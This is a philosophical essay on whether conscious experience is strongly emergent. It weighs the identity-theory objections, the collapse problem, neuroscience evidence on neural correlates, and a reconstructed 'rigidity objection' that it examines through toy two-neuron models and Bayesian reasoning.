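J. J. C. Smart, an early identity theorist, thought the need for such laws was a reason to reject the view that required them. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), he borrowed Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for experiences that are tied to the physical world by a law but have no place in the rest of physics. Science seemed to be on its way to explaining everything else in physical terms, and Smart found it unbelievable that sensations should be the one exception. He also thought the laws would be very odd, because an ultimate law of physics relates simple things to each other, while a law about an ache would relate something simple to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons.

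Broad's remark that a trans-ordinal law is as good as any other does not answer this complaint, because it shows only that the law would be useful, which Smart need not deny. A better reply for the emergentist is that a law can apply to a very large object without referring to its parts. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, but calculating its pull on the Moon takes little more than two masses and a distance. Perhaps experience depends on some equally simple feature of the brain. Chalmers's candidate was information, which he suggested might have both a physical and an experiential aspect, though he called the idea speculative.

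This only partly answers Smart's complaint. The mass of the Earth is approximately the sum of the masses of its parts, but the organisation of a brain is not a sum of anything. Woodward's difficulties with the threshold show how far emergentists are from describing that organisation in terms simple enough for a basic law. Other things being equal, then, Smart's complaint is a good reason to prefer the identity theory. It will not persuade people who already think that the identity theory leaves experience out, because they see a choice between odd laws and no account of pain at all.

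### The collapse objection

Smart thought the laws linking experience to the base would be too odd. Elanor Taylor objected in 2015 that experience may already be contained in the base. In *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*, she illustrates this with one of Broad's chemical examples. Broad held that complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine in isolation would not let anyone deduce that sodium chloride dissolves in water. But one of sodium's properties is that it forms a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine, so anyone with complete knowledge of sodium could deduce the solubility immediately. The supposed emergence collapses once this property is counted as part of the base.

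Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, states the objection in general form before arguing against it. If a property p emerges when certain components combine in a relation r, each component already has the property of being able to combine with the others in r to produce p. By the same reasoning, if neurons in a certain arrangement produce pain, each neuron has the property of contributing to pain in that arrangement, and a complete description of neurons would include that property. Woodward's account seems especially vulnerable to this objection, since he puts the power to generate consciousness in the particles from the start.

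An emergentist could exclude dispositions from the base, since the troublesome property is a disposition to produce something. Taylor replies that this looks like a rule invented to protect a favourite example, and that other versions of the objection use properties that are not dispositions. Emergentists need an independent reason for anything they exclude from the base.

Chalmers has such a reason. His ideal reasoner starts from a physical description of the world, which covers only structure and dynamics. "Produces pain when arranged like this" does not belong in that description because it describes neurons in terms of pain. This restriction comes from a view about physics that has nothing to do with collapse. Emergentists like Chalmers already accept that brains have the power to produce experience, and claim only that nobody could discover this from physics. Adding the power to the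 list of physical facts would give the reasoner the psychophysical law in advance.

Taylor's own solution is similar but more modest. In Molière's play, a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates the fact he was asked to explain. Saying that neurons have the power to produce pain likewise doesn't explain why they produce it. Taylor concludes that a property is emergent when there is no available explanation of why, as a matter of natural necessity, wholes with certain components in a certain relation always have it. This definition avoids collapse because the components' power to produce the property doesn't explain why the whole has it. But an explanation can be unavailable for different reasons, and Taylor accepts that showing that anything is metaphysically new requires further argument.

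The objection is harder to answer for those who, like Wilson, define strong emergence by new causal powers. When the thirsty woman reaches for a glass, her brain state gives rise to the thirst that causes the reaching. The brain state therefore seems to have the power to cause the reaching too, which would leave the thirst with no power that its base lacks. Umut Baysan and Wilson reply that the brain state has this power only indirectly, as an early event in a causal chain has the power to cause the last one. Taylor objects that the events in a chain happen at different times, whereas the brain state and the thirst exist at the same moment, so nothing makes one a more direct cause than the other. Her objection counts against laws that link brain states to simultaneous experiences, but on O'Connor and Wong's model the brain state comes before the experience, so the comparison with a chain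 is much closer.

Baysan and Wilson also suggest that a power may count as new because it depends on a fundamental interaction other than physical ones like gravity and electromagnetism. Taylor answers that the extra interaction then provides all the novelty, and the account of emergence adds nothing. She makes a similar point about their proposal that emergent properties belong to new objects. This is a fair criticism of emergence as a general theory of levels in nature, but it matters little if the question is only whether consciousness goes beyond physics, since a new fundamental interaction would do so. The interaction would also have to affect neurons in ways that the known forces do not, which experiments could in principle test.

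## How closely experience follows the state of the brain

Rigid dependence requires the same brain state always to come with the same experience, but it allows different brain states to come with the same experience, which is called multiple realisation. If the same dull toothache can occur with different neural activity, that is consistent with rigid dependence, but it shows that some details of the brain's activity make no difference to the toothache. The more such details there are, the less closely experience follows the state of the brain.

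### What a neural correlate is

Neuroscientists who look for the base of experience call it the "neural correlate of consciousness". The term is deliberately neutral about whether the neural activity causes the experience or is identical with it. Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, define a neural correlate in the standard way, as the smallest set of neural events that together suffice for a particular conscious experience.

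The definition requires that the events be sufficient for the experience, not that they be necessary. If a certain pattern of activity is a correlate of seeing red, then a person whose brain is otherwise working normally sees red whenever the pattern occurs. A slightly different group of neurons might also be sufficient. Michel and Lau think requiring necessity would be too strict, because biological systems are often degenerate, meaning that different structures can carry out the same function. They call a neural state that is identical with an experience a "constituent". A constituent would have to be necessary as well as sufficient, as H2O is for water.

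They also distinguish correlates from markers, which include any evidence that someone is conscious. Supporters of one theory used to regard an electrical brain wave called the P3b as a neural correlate of consciousness. Later experiments indicated that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, but doctors may still find it useful as a marker in examining patients who cannot respond.

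Brain activity can reliably accompany an experience without being its base. It may lead to the experience, result from it, or share a cause with it. Researchers can narrow down the candidates by changing the activity directly and asking people what they experience.

### Stimulating the visual cortex

A weak electric current in the visual cortex can make a person see a small flash of light, called a phosphene. *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* (2020) explains that each electrode produces a phosphene in a predictable place because the primary visual cortex, or V1, contains a map of the visual field. The study had five participants, three sighted and two blind, according to Live Science's *Blind people could 'see' letters that scientists drew on their brains*. Several phosphenes at once usually do not merge into a shape, though researchers had expected them to combine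 like pixels on a screen. The team had more success producing shapes when it traced a letter's outline across the cortex with the current.

Phosphenes do not require working eyes. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues implanted 96 penetrating electrodes in the visual cortex of a patient who had had no light perception for 16 years. Stimulating the cortex still produced visual experiences. Science Media Centre Spain reports that a later study added two more blind participants. Penetrating electrodes need 10 to 100 times less current than surface electrodes, which gives researchers finer control over where the current goes. According to the review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, the brightness, shape and position of a phosphene depend closely on the strength and timing of the current and on which electrodes are used.

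Even so, similar stimulation can have different results in different people. Another review, *Playing the electric light orchestra*, notes that most phosphenes are round, but that some patients have seen elongated ones. Some saw no colour, while others saw vivid reds and blues or colours they described as "from another world". These differences may come from where the electrodes were placed, the local wiring or changes in the cortex after years of blindness, so they do not show that the same brain state can produce different experiences.

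In tests with one participant, reported by the trade publication Eyesmart, recordings of his brain activity were better than the stimulator's settings at predicting what he would perceive. We would expect this if experience follows the state of the brain, but a result from a single participant only suggests that the brain's response matters more to perception than the current does.

Stimulation further along the visual pathway can have a more specific effect on what a person sees. The fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, contains patches that respond more to faces than to other things. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, stimulated such patches in one patient, and faces looked distorted. Faces looked normal when the researchers only pretended to stimulate, or when they stimulated a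 nearby site that did not respond selectively to faces.

*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes stimulating 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective, while patients looked at a real face by the bed. Patients reported distortions only when the current was on, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because they could not run a fully controlled experiment in the hospital. *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, 2014) found that stimulation on the left affected conscious face perception differently from stimulation on the right.

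These experiments are better evidence than correlations that experience depends on the brain, because the researchers chose when to change the brain and the experience changed with it. They are less useful for finding the smallest set of brain events sufficient for an experience. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom current at each of four face-selective sites also reduced face-selective activity in distant regions, some in the other hemisphere. Seeing a distorted face might therefore depend on the stimulated site, the regions connected to it, or both.

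### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetics affect whether a person has any experience at all. As the dose of a drug such as propofol rises, patients become drowsy and then stop responding, and they usually remember nothing of the operation. Large, slow waves replace much of the fast, irregular electrical activity of the waking brain. When the drug wears off, the patient wakes up. These effects would be hard to explain if experience did not depend heavily on what neurons are doing.

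Propofol mainly strengthens inhibitory signals between neurons, while ketamine mainly blocks a type of excitatory receptor, so no single molecular change seems to be necessary for anaesthesia. Unresponsive patients on ketamine may later report vivid, dreamlike experiences. Some patients given other anaesthetics can squeeze a hand when asked, if a cuff keeps the muscle-relaxing drug out of that arm, and most of them do not remember it later. Being unresponsive or having no memory of an experience is therefore not the same as being unconscious.

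Some researchers seek a more direct measure of consciousness by estimating how complex and unified a brain's activity is. These estimates come from integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness is identical with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure. Michel and Lau accept that, despite some contrary findings, evidence supports using the estimates to distinguish waking and dreaming from coma, anaesthesia and dreamless sleep. But conscious people also think and remember more than people in a coma, so the estimates may reflect thought and memory rather than experience itself. Michel and Lau therefore treat them as markers.

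### Matching the structure of colour experience

The experiments described so far each relate one change in the brain to one change in experience. One could also compare a whole range of experiences with a whole range of brain states. People judge red to be more like orange than like green, and such judgements place the hues in a ring. If experience follows the brain closely, the neural patterns for red should also be more like those for orange than like those for green.

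Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, base a position they call neurophenomenal structuralism on this idea. They hold that, for scientific purposes, an experience is the one it is because of its place in a network of similarities and differences, and that the structure of neural activity mirrors this network. On this view, orange is whatever lies midway between red and yellow, is far from turquoise, and so on. Fink and colleagues conclude that someone who could only ever experience one colour could not know which colour it was. They also expect people with red-green colour blindness to experience all colours differently from other people, not just red and green, because the whole network has changed.

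"Mirrors" has an exact meaning here. Let N be the set of possible neural patterns and P the set of possible experiences. Fink and colleagues expect a function h from N to P that reaches every experience in P and preserves relations. If the relation is comparative similarity, the condition is:

R(n₁, n₂, n₃) → S(h(n₁), h(n₂), h(n₃))

R means that the pattern n₁ is more like n₂ than like n₃, and S means the same for the corresponding experiences. Fink and colleagues want to allow that several patterns may produce the same experience, because people can still see colours the same way after some of their neurons have died.

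The condition still limits how different those patterns can be. Suppose that n and n′ both produce red and that m produces orange. If n were more like m than like n′, red would be more like orange than like red, which is absurd. All the patterns that produce red must therefore lie close together compared with the patterns for other colours. This dependence is fairly tight, though it allows some variation. If several brain areas can each produce colour experience, as Fink and colleagues think is possible, the condition would apply within each area.

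Their main evidence is a 2009 study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger. Participants looked at eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in a standard colour space, while a functional MRI scanner measured changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Brouwer and Heeger then reduced the patterns in each visual area to the two dimensions that captured most of the variation. In area V4, the patterns formed a closed ring with the colours in the right order. They did not in V1, and in the motion-sensitive area MT+ they were scattered at random. Yet a computer could identify the colour a person was looking at more accurately from V1 than from V4. V1 therefore contains plenty of information about colour, but its patterns are arranged differently from the way people experience the colours.

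Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is currently the best candidate for the correlate of colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage. They do not claim a perfect match. Brouwer and Heeger again found V4 to be the best match in 2013, using a different colour space. But different psychophysical methods produce spaces with slightly different shapes, and it is not clear which one captures the structure of experience. A scanner that averages over many neurons may also miss a better match elsewhere, or show one that does not exist.

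### Does the brain use the structure?

Another difficulty for the claim that the brain mirrors experience is that researchers cannot put an experience beside a brain scan, as *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) points out. They construct the colour ring from judgements such as "purple is more like blue than orange is", so they are comparing the brain with behaviour. For colour, the judgements are consistent enough that this may not matter much. Smell is less settled. In 1916 Hans Henning arranged odours in a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He based the six on descriptions that he and two collaborators made on a walk through a botanical garden. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions the space of odours has.

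Paßler and Doerig argue that similarity judgements can tell us about a neural structure only if that structure helps to produce them. This rules out the physical arrangement of neurons. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but if someone moved a neuron and kept all its connections and signals the same, the rest of the brain would respond as before. If experience depended on the arrangement, it would change without the person being able to report the change.

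The influence must also be orderly, with larger changes in the structure making larger differences to what people report. A lantern that shines more brightly for a larger army works this way. Paul Revere's signal did not, because two lanterns were no more suitable than one for signalling an attack by sea.

Later stages of processing may not use even an orderly pattern in V4. They might pick out the most active group of neurons and ignore the rest. Orange would then be as different from red as from blue, and the ring would have no effect on judgement. This is a serious possibility, because Qasim Zaidi and Bevil Conway have proposed a mechanism of this kind for colour.

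Finally, the same structure can represent different things in different parts of the brain. Colours vary from red to green and from yellow to blue, and emotions vary from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to excited. Both could correspond to neural spaces with the same shape, and one would be about colour because of how it connects with the eyes, behaviour and the rest of the brain. Paßler and Doerig conclude that the activity of a single area cannot determine what someone experiences.

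Experience would then not depend on details such as the exact position of a cell, but the base of an experience of red would extend well beyond V4. However, the argument considers only structures that affect reports. If a structure affected experience but not reports, researchers using these criteria would wrongly exclude it from the base, and no experiment based on reports would reveal the mistake.

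### Different brain activity, similar experience

A cortical neuron rarely responds to the same stimulus in exactly the same way twice. If a neuron fires ten times on average when a certain picture appears, it may fire six times on one occasion and fourteen on the next, though the viewer notices no difference. Much of this variation could cancel out across thousands of neurons, in which case the experience would depend on the activity of the group. But some of the variation is shared by many neurons and does not cancel out. Either experience is insensitive to this shared variation, or it varies slightly without anyone noticing.

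Circuits that are built differently can also do the same thing. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 by simulating more than 20 million versions of a three-cell computer model of the pyloric circuit, which drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. The versions combined different cell properties and connection strengths, and very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

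These simulations concern only function. Applying them to experience requires assuming that experience depends on a circuit's activity and not on the connections that produce it. Supporters of IIT would reject this assumption. Michel and Lau explain that the strong version of the theory allows different materials to have the same experience, but not different causal structures. On this version, two circuits with the same rhythm but different connections could differ in experience.

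Recovery after injury is also evidence that experience follows the state of the brain only loosely. After a stroke, surviving regions can partly take over from damaged ones. Some change is possible even after years of blindness. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes an improvement in visual function after microstimulation of the visual cortex. But people who regain an ability may not regain exactly the same experience, and tests of ability would not reveal the difference.

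Rewired brains are more informative because the same region can begin to receive different signals. After losing a hand, some people feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. The usual but disputed explanation is that signals from the face now activate the part of the cortex that once served the hand. When people blind from an early age read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active, but they feel dots under their fingers and do not see flashes. Comparing such cases in 2003, the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë said that the hand area "dominates", because its activity is still felt as touch on the hand, while the visual cortex "defers" to its new source of signals.

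The cases of the Braille readers are hard to reconcile with the view that activity in a particular brain region always comes with a particular kind of experience. They are consistent with experience depending rigidly on the brain as a whole, since these readers' brains differ from sighted people's in their connections and activity. The cases also fit Paßler and Doerig's view that the wider network helps determine what an experience is like.

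### A test of two theories

Neuroscientists also disagree about which parts of the brain matter most for consciousness. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Supporters of IIT expect the physical base of consciousness to lie mainly towards the back of the brain. The project, often called the Cogitate study, had 256 participants. Both sides agreed in advance on what would count against their theory, and neutral teams collected the data.

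The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers used functional MRI with 120 of them and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, with 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients whose brain activity was recorded by electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | What IIT's supporters expected | What workspace theorists expected | What happened |
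|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the picture? | Mainly areas at the back | Prefrontal cortex as well | Both distinguished faces from objects, but only areas at the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed lasting activity; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both responses at the expected times |
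| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Synchrony at the back did not last; only an exploratory analysis found the expected prefrontal link |

Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, says that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and that the more important lesson is how limited the measurements were. Workspace theorists might reply that the prefrontal cortex enables experience without carrying all its details, which Fink and colleagues also consider possible. Ferrante and colleagues accept that the prefrontal cortex's role may need redefining.

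The most interesting result for the question of close dependence is that brain activity changed a lot while the picture stayed the same. Someone who looks at a face for a second and a half presumably sees it the whole time. But only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity for as long as the picture was there, and most of the others recorded a response only when it appeared. Information about which way the face was turned was weak in this analysis and faded after half a second. Perhaps a small group of active neurons is enough to sustain the experience, or the brain holds the information in a form the electrodes could not detect. The experience may also become less detailed without people noticing.

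This experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right. The researchers say they aimed to challenge the two theories, not to find the neural correlates of consciousness. Every picture was easy to see, so they could not compare pictures people saw with pictures they missed. They also had no recordings from single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same theories in non-human primates and mice.

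### What the correlations leave open

People's reports may be much coarser than their experiences. Two very similar shades of blue can look the same when seen one after the other but different side by side. If small fluctuations in neural activity slightly altered a colour from moment to moment, a person would probably call it the same colour throughout. When a participant says that nothing has changed, we learn only that no large change took place. So the evidence that experience depends only loosely on the brain is weaker than it looks, and so is any claim that experience follows the brain down to the last neuron.

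No study has sampled the same brain state twice. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, and the memory of one trial is enough to make the brain different on the next. Researchers therefore average over many trials, or look for similar experiences when brain states are similar. Their results make it reasonable to believe that experience depends systematically on the brain, but they do not show whether this dependence has exceptions. If an identical brain state failed to produce the usual experience once in a thousand times, the present data would look the same.

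If a perfect scanner always allowed scientists to predict exactly what a person would report, identity theorists would say it had detected the experience itself. Functionalists would say it had detected whatever fills the experience's causal role, and strong emergentists would say it had detected the state to which a psychophysical law applies. Fink and colleagues are openly sympathetic to a structural account of experience, but they allow that their position may have a non-reductive reading.

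## The rigidity objection and the replies to it

No philosopher seems to have published an argument under the name "rigidity objection". It is a reconstruction from claims that different writers make for different purposes, and some of those writers believe in strong emergence themselves. Set out in premises, it runs:

1. A strongly emergent property has some independence from its base.
2. Experience has no independence from the state of the brain.
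3. Therefore experience is not strongly emergent.

The first premise reflects how philosophers usually describe emergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, emergent properties depend on a base but have some autonomy from it, and strong emergentists claim more autonomy than weak emergentists do. The second premise goes further than the neuroscience. Experiments support the view that experience depends systematically on the brain, but they do not show that this dependence has no exceptions.

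Scheffel, in *On the Solvability of the Mind-Body Problem*, remarks that if every conscious process has a physical counterpart, emergence "may seem like a contradiction", but argues that consciousness is emergent anyway. The inference he resists appears in *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012), which reports wide agreement among experts that the underlying microstructure determines a mental state like pain, and that pain is thus weakly emergent. It adds that many people stress that nobody has yet reduced a mental state to its microstructure.

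The "thus" needs an argument, because strong emergentists like Chalmers also think the microstructure determines the pain. If a base can determine a property that cannot be deduced from it, then showing that the brain determines experience does not show that experience is weakly emergent.

### Being distinct and varying separately

"Independence" can mean being a different thing from the base, or being able to vary while the base stays the same. Every electron has the same mass and charge, so the two never vary separately among electrons, but physicists still count them as two properties. An emergentist can say that experience and brain activity are likewise two different things that always go together. The objector can reply that physicists have other evidence that mass and charge are distinct, since a neutron has mass but no charge, whereas nobody has found an experience without brain activity.

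The reply is a good reason to ask the emergentist for more evidence, but it does not show that things must vary separately to be distinct.

A related worry is that nothing could be both dependent and fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers it with a distinction it credits to O'Connor. A property is "basic" if it is found everywhere and does not depend on any arrangement of other things. It is "fundamental", in the relevant sense, if it does not consist in such an arrangement. Mass is both, but a strongly emergent pain would be only fundamental, because it would depend on neurons being suitably arranged without consisting in their arrangement.

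Wilson makes a similar point about definitions. If "fundamental" means that each fundamental thing is independent of all the others, that definition rules out a common understanding of strong emergence. She points out that the definition could instead require that the fundamental things, taken together, depend on nothing else. A pain could then depend on particles and still be fundamental.

Some definitions of strong emergence do require a loose connection between the emergent property and its base. Scheffel says that the behaviour of an ontologically emergent property (his term for a strongly emergent one) could not have any law-like or even statistical relation to its low-level components. By this standard, a single psychophysical law would show that experience is not strongly emergent. But the standard is unusual. Laws are central to both Broad's and Chalmers's accounts, and Wilson says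 that accounts of emergence typically agree that there is a lawful connection with the base.

Scheffel himself assumes that experience supervenes on the brain, and he looks for its independence in complexity. He illustrates the idea with a simple rule for generating numbers:

xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ(1 − xₙ)

If λ is 3.9 and the first number is 0.5, the next three are 0.975, about 0.095 and about 0.336. Each number determines the next. But for all but a few values of λ, no compact formula gives a distant term directly, so finding the thousandth number requires calculating the ones before it. Scheffel argues that the brain is far more complicated than this, and that quantum mechanics limits how much information the material universe can process. He concludes that consciousness is irreducible even in principle, because deducing it from neural processes would exceed that limit.

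If Scheffel's calculation is right, nobody in the universe could carry out the deduction. But limits on computers made of the universe's matter don't apply to Chalmers's ideal reasoner, so Scheffel is describing something closer to weak emergence as Chalmers defines it.

### A brain with two neurons

A small example helps distinguish rigidity from deducibility. Suppose a creature's brain has two neurons, A and B, each either on or off, so the brain has four possible states. A lamp connected to the neurons lights whenever at least one of them is on. The last three columns of the table describe three possible laws about what the creature experiences.

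| Neuron A | Neuron B | Lamp | Fixed law | Chancy law | Law with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | dark | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| off | on | lit | blue | blue | blue |
| on | off | lit | red | red (90%) or blue (10%) | red |
| on | on | lit | green | green | green, or yellow if the last experience was blue |

The lamp and the fixed law are equally rigid. Whenever A is on and B is off, the lamp is lit and the creature sees red. But a reasoner who knew the wiring could deduce what the lamp does. If Chalmers is right, the same reasoner could not deduce from any facts about the neurons that the creature sees red, or that it sees anything. A fixed law assigns one of four outcomes (seeing nothing, blue, red or green) to each of the four states, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible fixed laws. Each is compatible with the same neurons doing the same things, and only a further law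 of nature determines which one holds.

The experiences under the fixed law are therefore strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, although they have no freedom to vary. Someone might argue that such a law is derivable, but that would be an objection to the argument from structure and dynamics, and the rigidity of the table would not strengthen it.

*On emergence and consciousness*, a discussion on an online philosophy forum, contains a short version of this dispute. One participant claims that if some function gives a system's property in terms of the properties of its parts, the system must be reducible. Another replies that supervenience alone guarantees such a function, even for irreducible properties. The reply is correct, because a mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. The fixed law is a function in this sense, but such a pairing can exist even if no one could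 work it out from the inputs.

Under the chancy law, the same brain state sometimes comes with red and sometimes with blue, so experience is no longer rigid. The law with memory is more complicated. Two creatures with both neurons on can have different experiences because one has just seen blue and the other red. But someone who knew the whole sequence of brain states could still predict what each would see, since their earlier experiences followed from earlier brain states.

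Experience becomes more genuinely independent when chance is combined with memory. Suppose that the chancy law holds when only A is on, the law with memory holds when both neurons are on, and a creature's brain goes from the first state to the second. In 90% of cases the creature sees red and then green, and in the other 10% it sees blue and then yellow. Someone who knew only the physical history would give yellow a probability of 0.1, but someone who also knew that the creature had just seen blue would be certain that yellow came next.

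If human experience followed a chancy law with memory, the second premise of the objection would be false. O'Connor and Wong's causal account allows for this, but there is no good evidence that it is the case. The objection also has difficulty with a fixed law, which satisfies the second premise but is compatible with strong emergence.

People sometimes also find the fixed law unsatisfying because blue just appears when neuron B turns on. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) objects that on the strong-emergence view, a subjective reality "simply switches on" with no intelligible explanation of how or why. This is close to Strawson's complaint that emergence would be brute. It applies just as much to the chancy law, because it concerns whether the link makes sense rather than how tight it is.

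### Four things "rigid" could mean

So far "rigid" has meant only that the same base state always comes with the same experience. If this holds in the actual world, it refutes anyone who claims that the real laws are chancy, and anyone who accepts Scheffel's definition must say that experience is not strongly emergent. It does not threaten Chalmers's definition or Wilson's, since both allow for exceptionless laws. (Wilson's definition requires them, at least for the actual world and others with relevantly similar laws.)

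A stricter kind of rigidity requires the structure of experience to match the structure of the base in detail. Neurophenomenal structuralists such as Fink and colleagues expect similar neural patterns to come with similar colour experiences. This kind of rigidity threatens non-deducibility more seriously, because a reasoner could use the match to narrow down which experience goes with which state.

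Suppose that each of the two neurons' four states now comes with a different colour: red, yellow, green or blue. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair states with colours. People arrange these colours in a ring, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. The brain states can also be arranged in a ring, with neighbouring states differing in one neuron and opposite states in both. If opposite colours must go with opposite states, only 8 of the 24 pairings remain. If the reasoner also learns that red goes with both neurons being off, green must go with both being on, and two pairings are left. Learning which state goes with yellow or blue would then determine the whole pairing.

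If the ring were less symmetrical, its structure alone might allow only one pairing. But the reasoner would still need to know that there are four colour experiences and how they resemble each other, and Chalmers denies that the reasoner could get these facts about experience from physics. Matching structure defeats his view only if being red consists entirely in occupying a certain place in such a structure. This is a version of the claim that his third premise denies, that truths about experience are just truths about structure and dynamics. A very close match might make that claim more attractive, but an emergentist would also expect such a match from a simple, orderly psychophysical law.

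"Rigid" might also mean that experience has no dynamics of its own, so that what happens next depends only on the base. This threatens Wilson's definition, which requires a strongly emergent feature to have at least one new power. A natural test is whether knowing the experience improves predictions about the brain. If B is the present brain state, E the present experience and B′ the next brain state, experience seems to make no difference when:

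Pr(B′ | B, E) = Pr(B′ | B)

But under a fixed law this equation always holds, even if experience has powers. The creature sees blue whenever only B is on, so anyone who knows the brain state already knows the experience. If the blue helps to turn neuron A on, the observed sequence of brain states is the same as if the neurons had done it alone. An observer could not separate the two explanations by comparing the same brain state with and without the blue, because under this law that state never occurs without it. To rule out new powers, someone would have to show that known physical forces fully account for the next state, which is a matter of causal closure.

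The fourth meaning is sensitivity to low-level detail. Emergent properties in physics are typically insensitive to such detail. For example, the magnetic flux trapped in a superconducting ring comes in whole multiples of h/2e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. This unit is the same for lead and niobium, and small impurities in the metal do not change it. Robert Laughlin and David Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, argue that higher-level principles of organisation produce exact regularities of this kind, whatever the microscopic details. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many writers take similar behaviour in diverse systems, and stability when the details change, as signs of emergence.

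A version of the rigidity objection could rest on the idea that emergent properties do not depend on most of the detail below them. If experience depended on all of that detail, it would not look emergent. But experience does not seem to depend on every detail. People fail to notice some neural variation, which is evidence against such dependence, though not decisive, and *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics* accepts that different neural states can go with the same conscious state.

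Even if experience were extremely sensitive, the physicists' examples would be a poor standard for strong emergence. Insensitivity limits what someone can infer about the lower level from the higher one, whereas deduction goes from the lower level to the higher. A person who measures the trapped flux cannot tell from h/2e whether the ring is made of lead or niobium, but a reasoner who knew everything about the metal might still be able to deduce the flux. Similarly, someone who knows the states of the two neurons can deduce that the lamp is lit, even though seeing the lit lamp would not tell them which neuron is on. Chalmers observes that learning and memory might exist in a universe without protons and electrons, and uses this to illustrate why high-level laws seem irreducible even when they are deducible.

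Laughlin and Pines would contest the deduction. They argue that physicists have to approximate to get from the equations for electrons and nuclei to the behaviour of matter, and that approximate calculations cannot predict an exact result. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) also stresses that deriving higher-level phenomena always involves approximations or limits. It raises the question of whether the variables used can be deduced from the lower level, and links strong emergence to multiple realisation. These are good reasons to doubt that physicists could have discovered superconductivity by calculation alone, but weaker reasons to think it is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, because his ideal reasoner has all the low-level facts and does not need to approximate.

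Physicalists also use insensitivity to detail. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sorts versions of physicalism by how tightly they tie the mental to the physical, with identity the tightest. Non-reductive physicalists hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones but do not reduce to them, typically because different physical states can realise the same mental property. If experience depended on every detail of the brain, these physicalists would lose one of their main reasons for rejecting reduction. Strong emergentists would lose less, because a psychophysical law can be as detailed as the facts require. A very detailed law would, however, be less plausible as a basic one.

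### The objection as a matter of probability

A defender of the objection may give up the claim that rigidity is incompatible with strong emergence, and say only that it is evidence against it. An illustrative calculation shows how this could work. Let I be the identity theory, S strong emergence and T the finding that experience covaries tightly with the brain. Suppose that one of the two theories is true and that each starts with a probability of 0.5. The identity theory makes T certain, because nothing can vary separately from itself. Strong emergence seems to leave more possibilities open, so suppose it gives T a probability of only 0.2. By Bayes' theorem:

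Pr(S | T) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6

The probability of strong emergence falls from one half to one sixth. The reasoning behind this is respectable. A theory deserves credit when it could have been refuted but wasn't, and the identity theory was easier to refute. A single real exception would have refuted it, while an emergentist could have responded by adopting a probabilistic law.

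The result depends on the 0.2, which does not come from any experiment. One way to get it is to split the emergentist's initial 50% into 10% for a version with fixed laws and 40% for versions with looser ones, and to assume that the looser laws would never produce T. Finding T then eliminates the 40%. The identity theory keeps its 50% and the fixed-law version its 10%, so the fixed-law version has one sixth of what is left. But the identity theory is still five times as probable as the fixed-law version, just as it was before anyone found T, so the finding counts only against the looser versions.

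Emergentists like Chalmers say that fixed laws are part of their view. Strong emergence in their sense makes T as certain as the identity theory does, and the calculation becomes:

Pr(S | T) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/2

Broad wrote in 1925, long before anyone could watch a working brain in a scanner, that the base completely determines an emergent property. So the fixed laws are not a recent addition made to fit the evidence, as the objector may suspect. Broad did know that injuries and drugs affect the mind, however, so he was not making a blind prediction.

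The objector also has to argue from what neuroscientists have actually found, which is weaker than T. Existing experiments could have missed rare exceptions, so many of the looser versions of strong emergence predict the same results. If the actual findings had a probability of 0.8 under strong emergence, the probability of strong emergence would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

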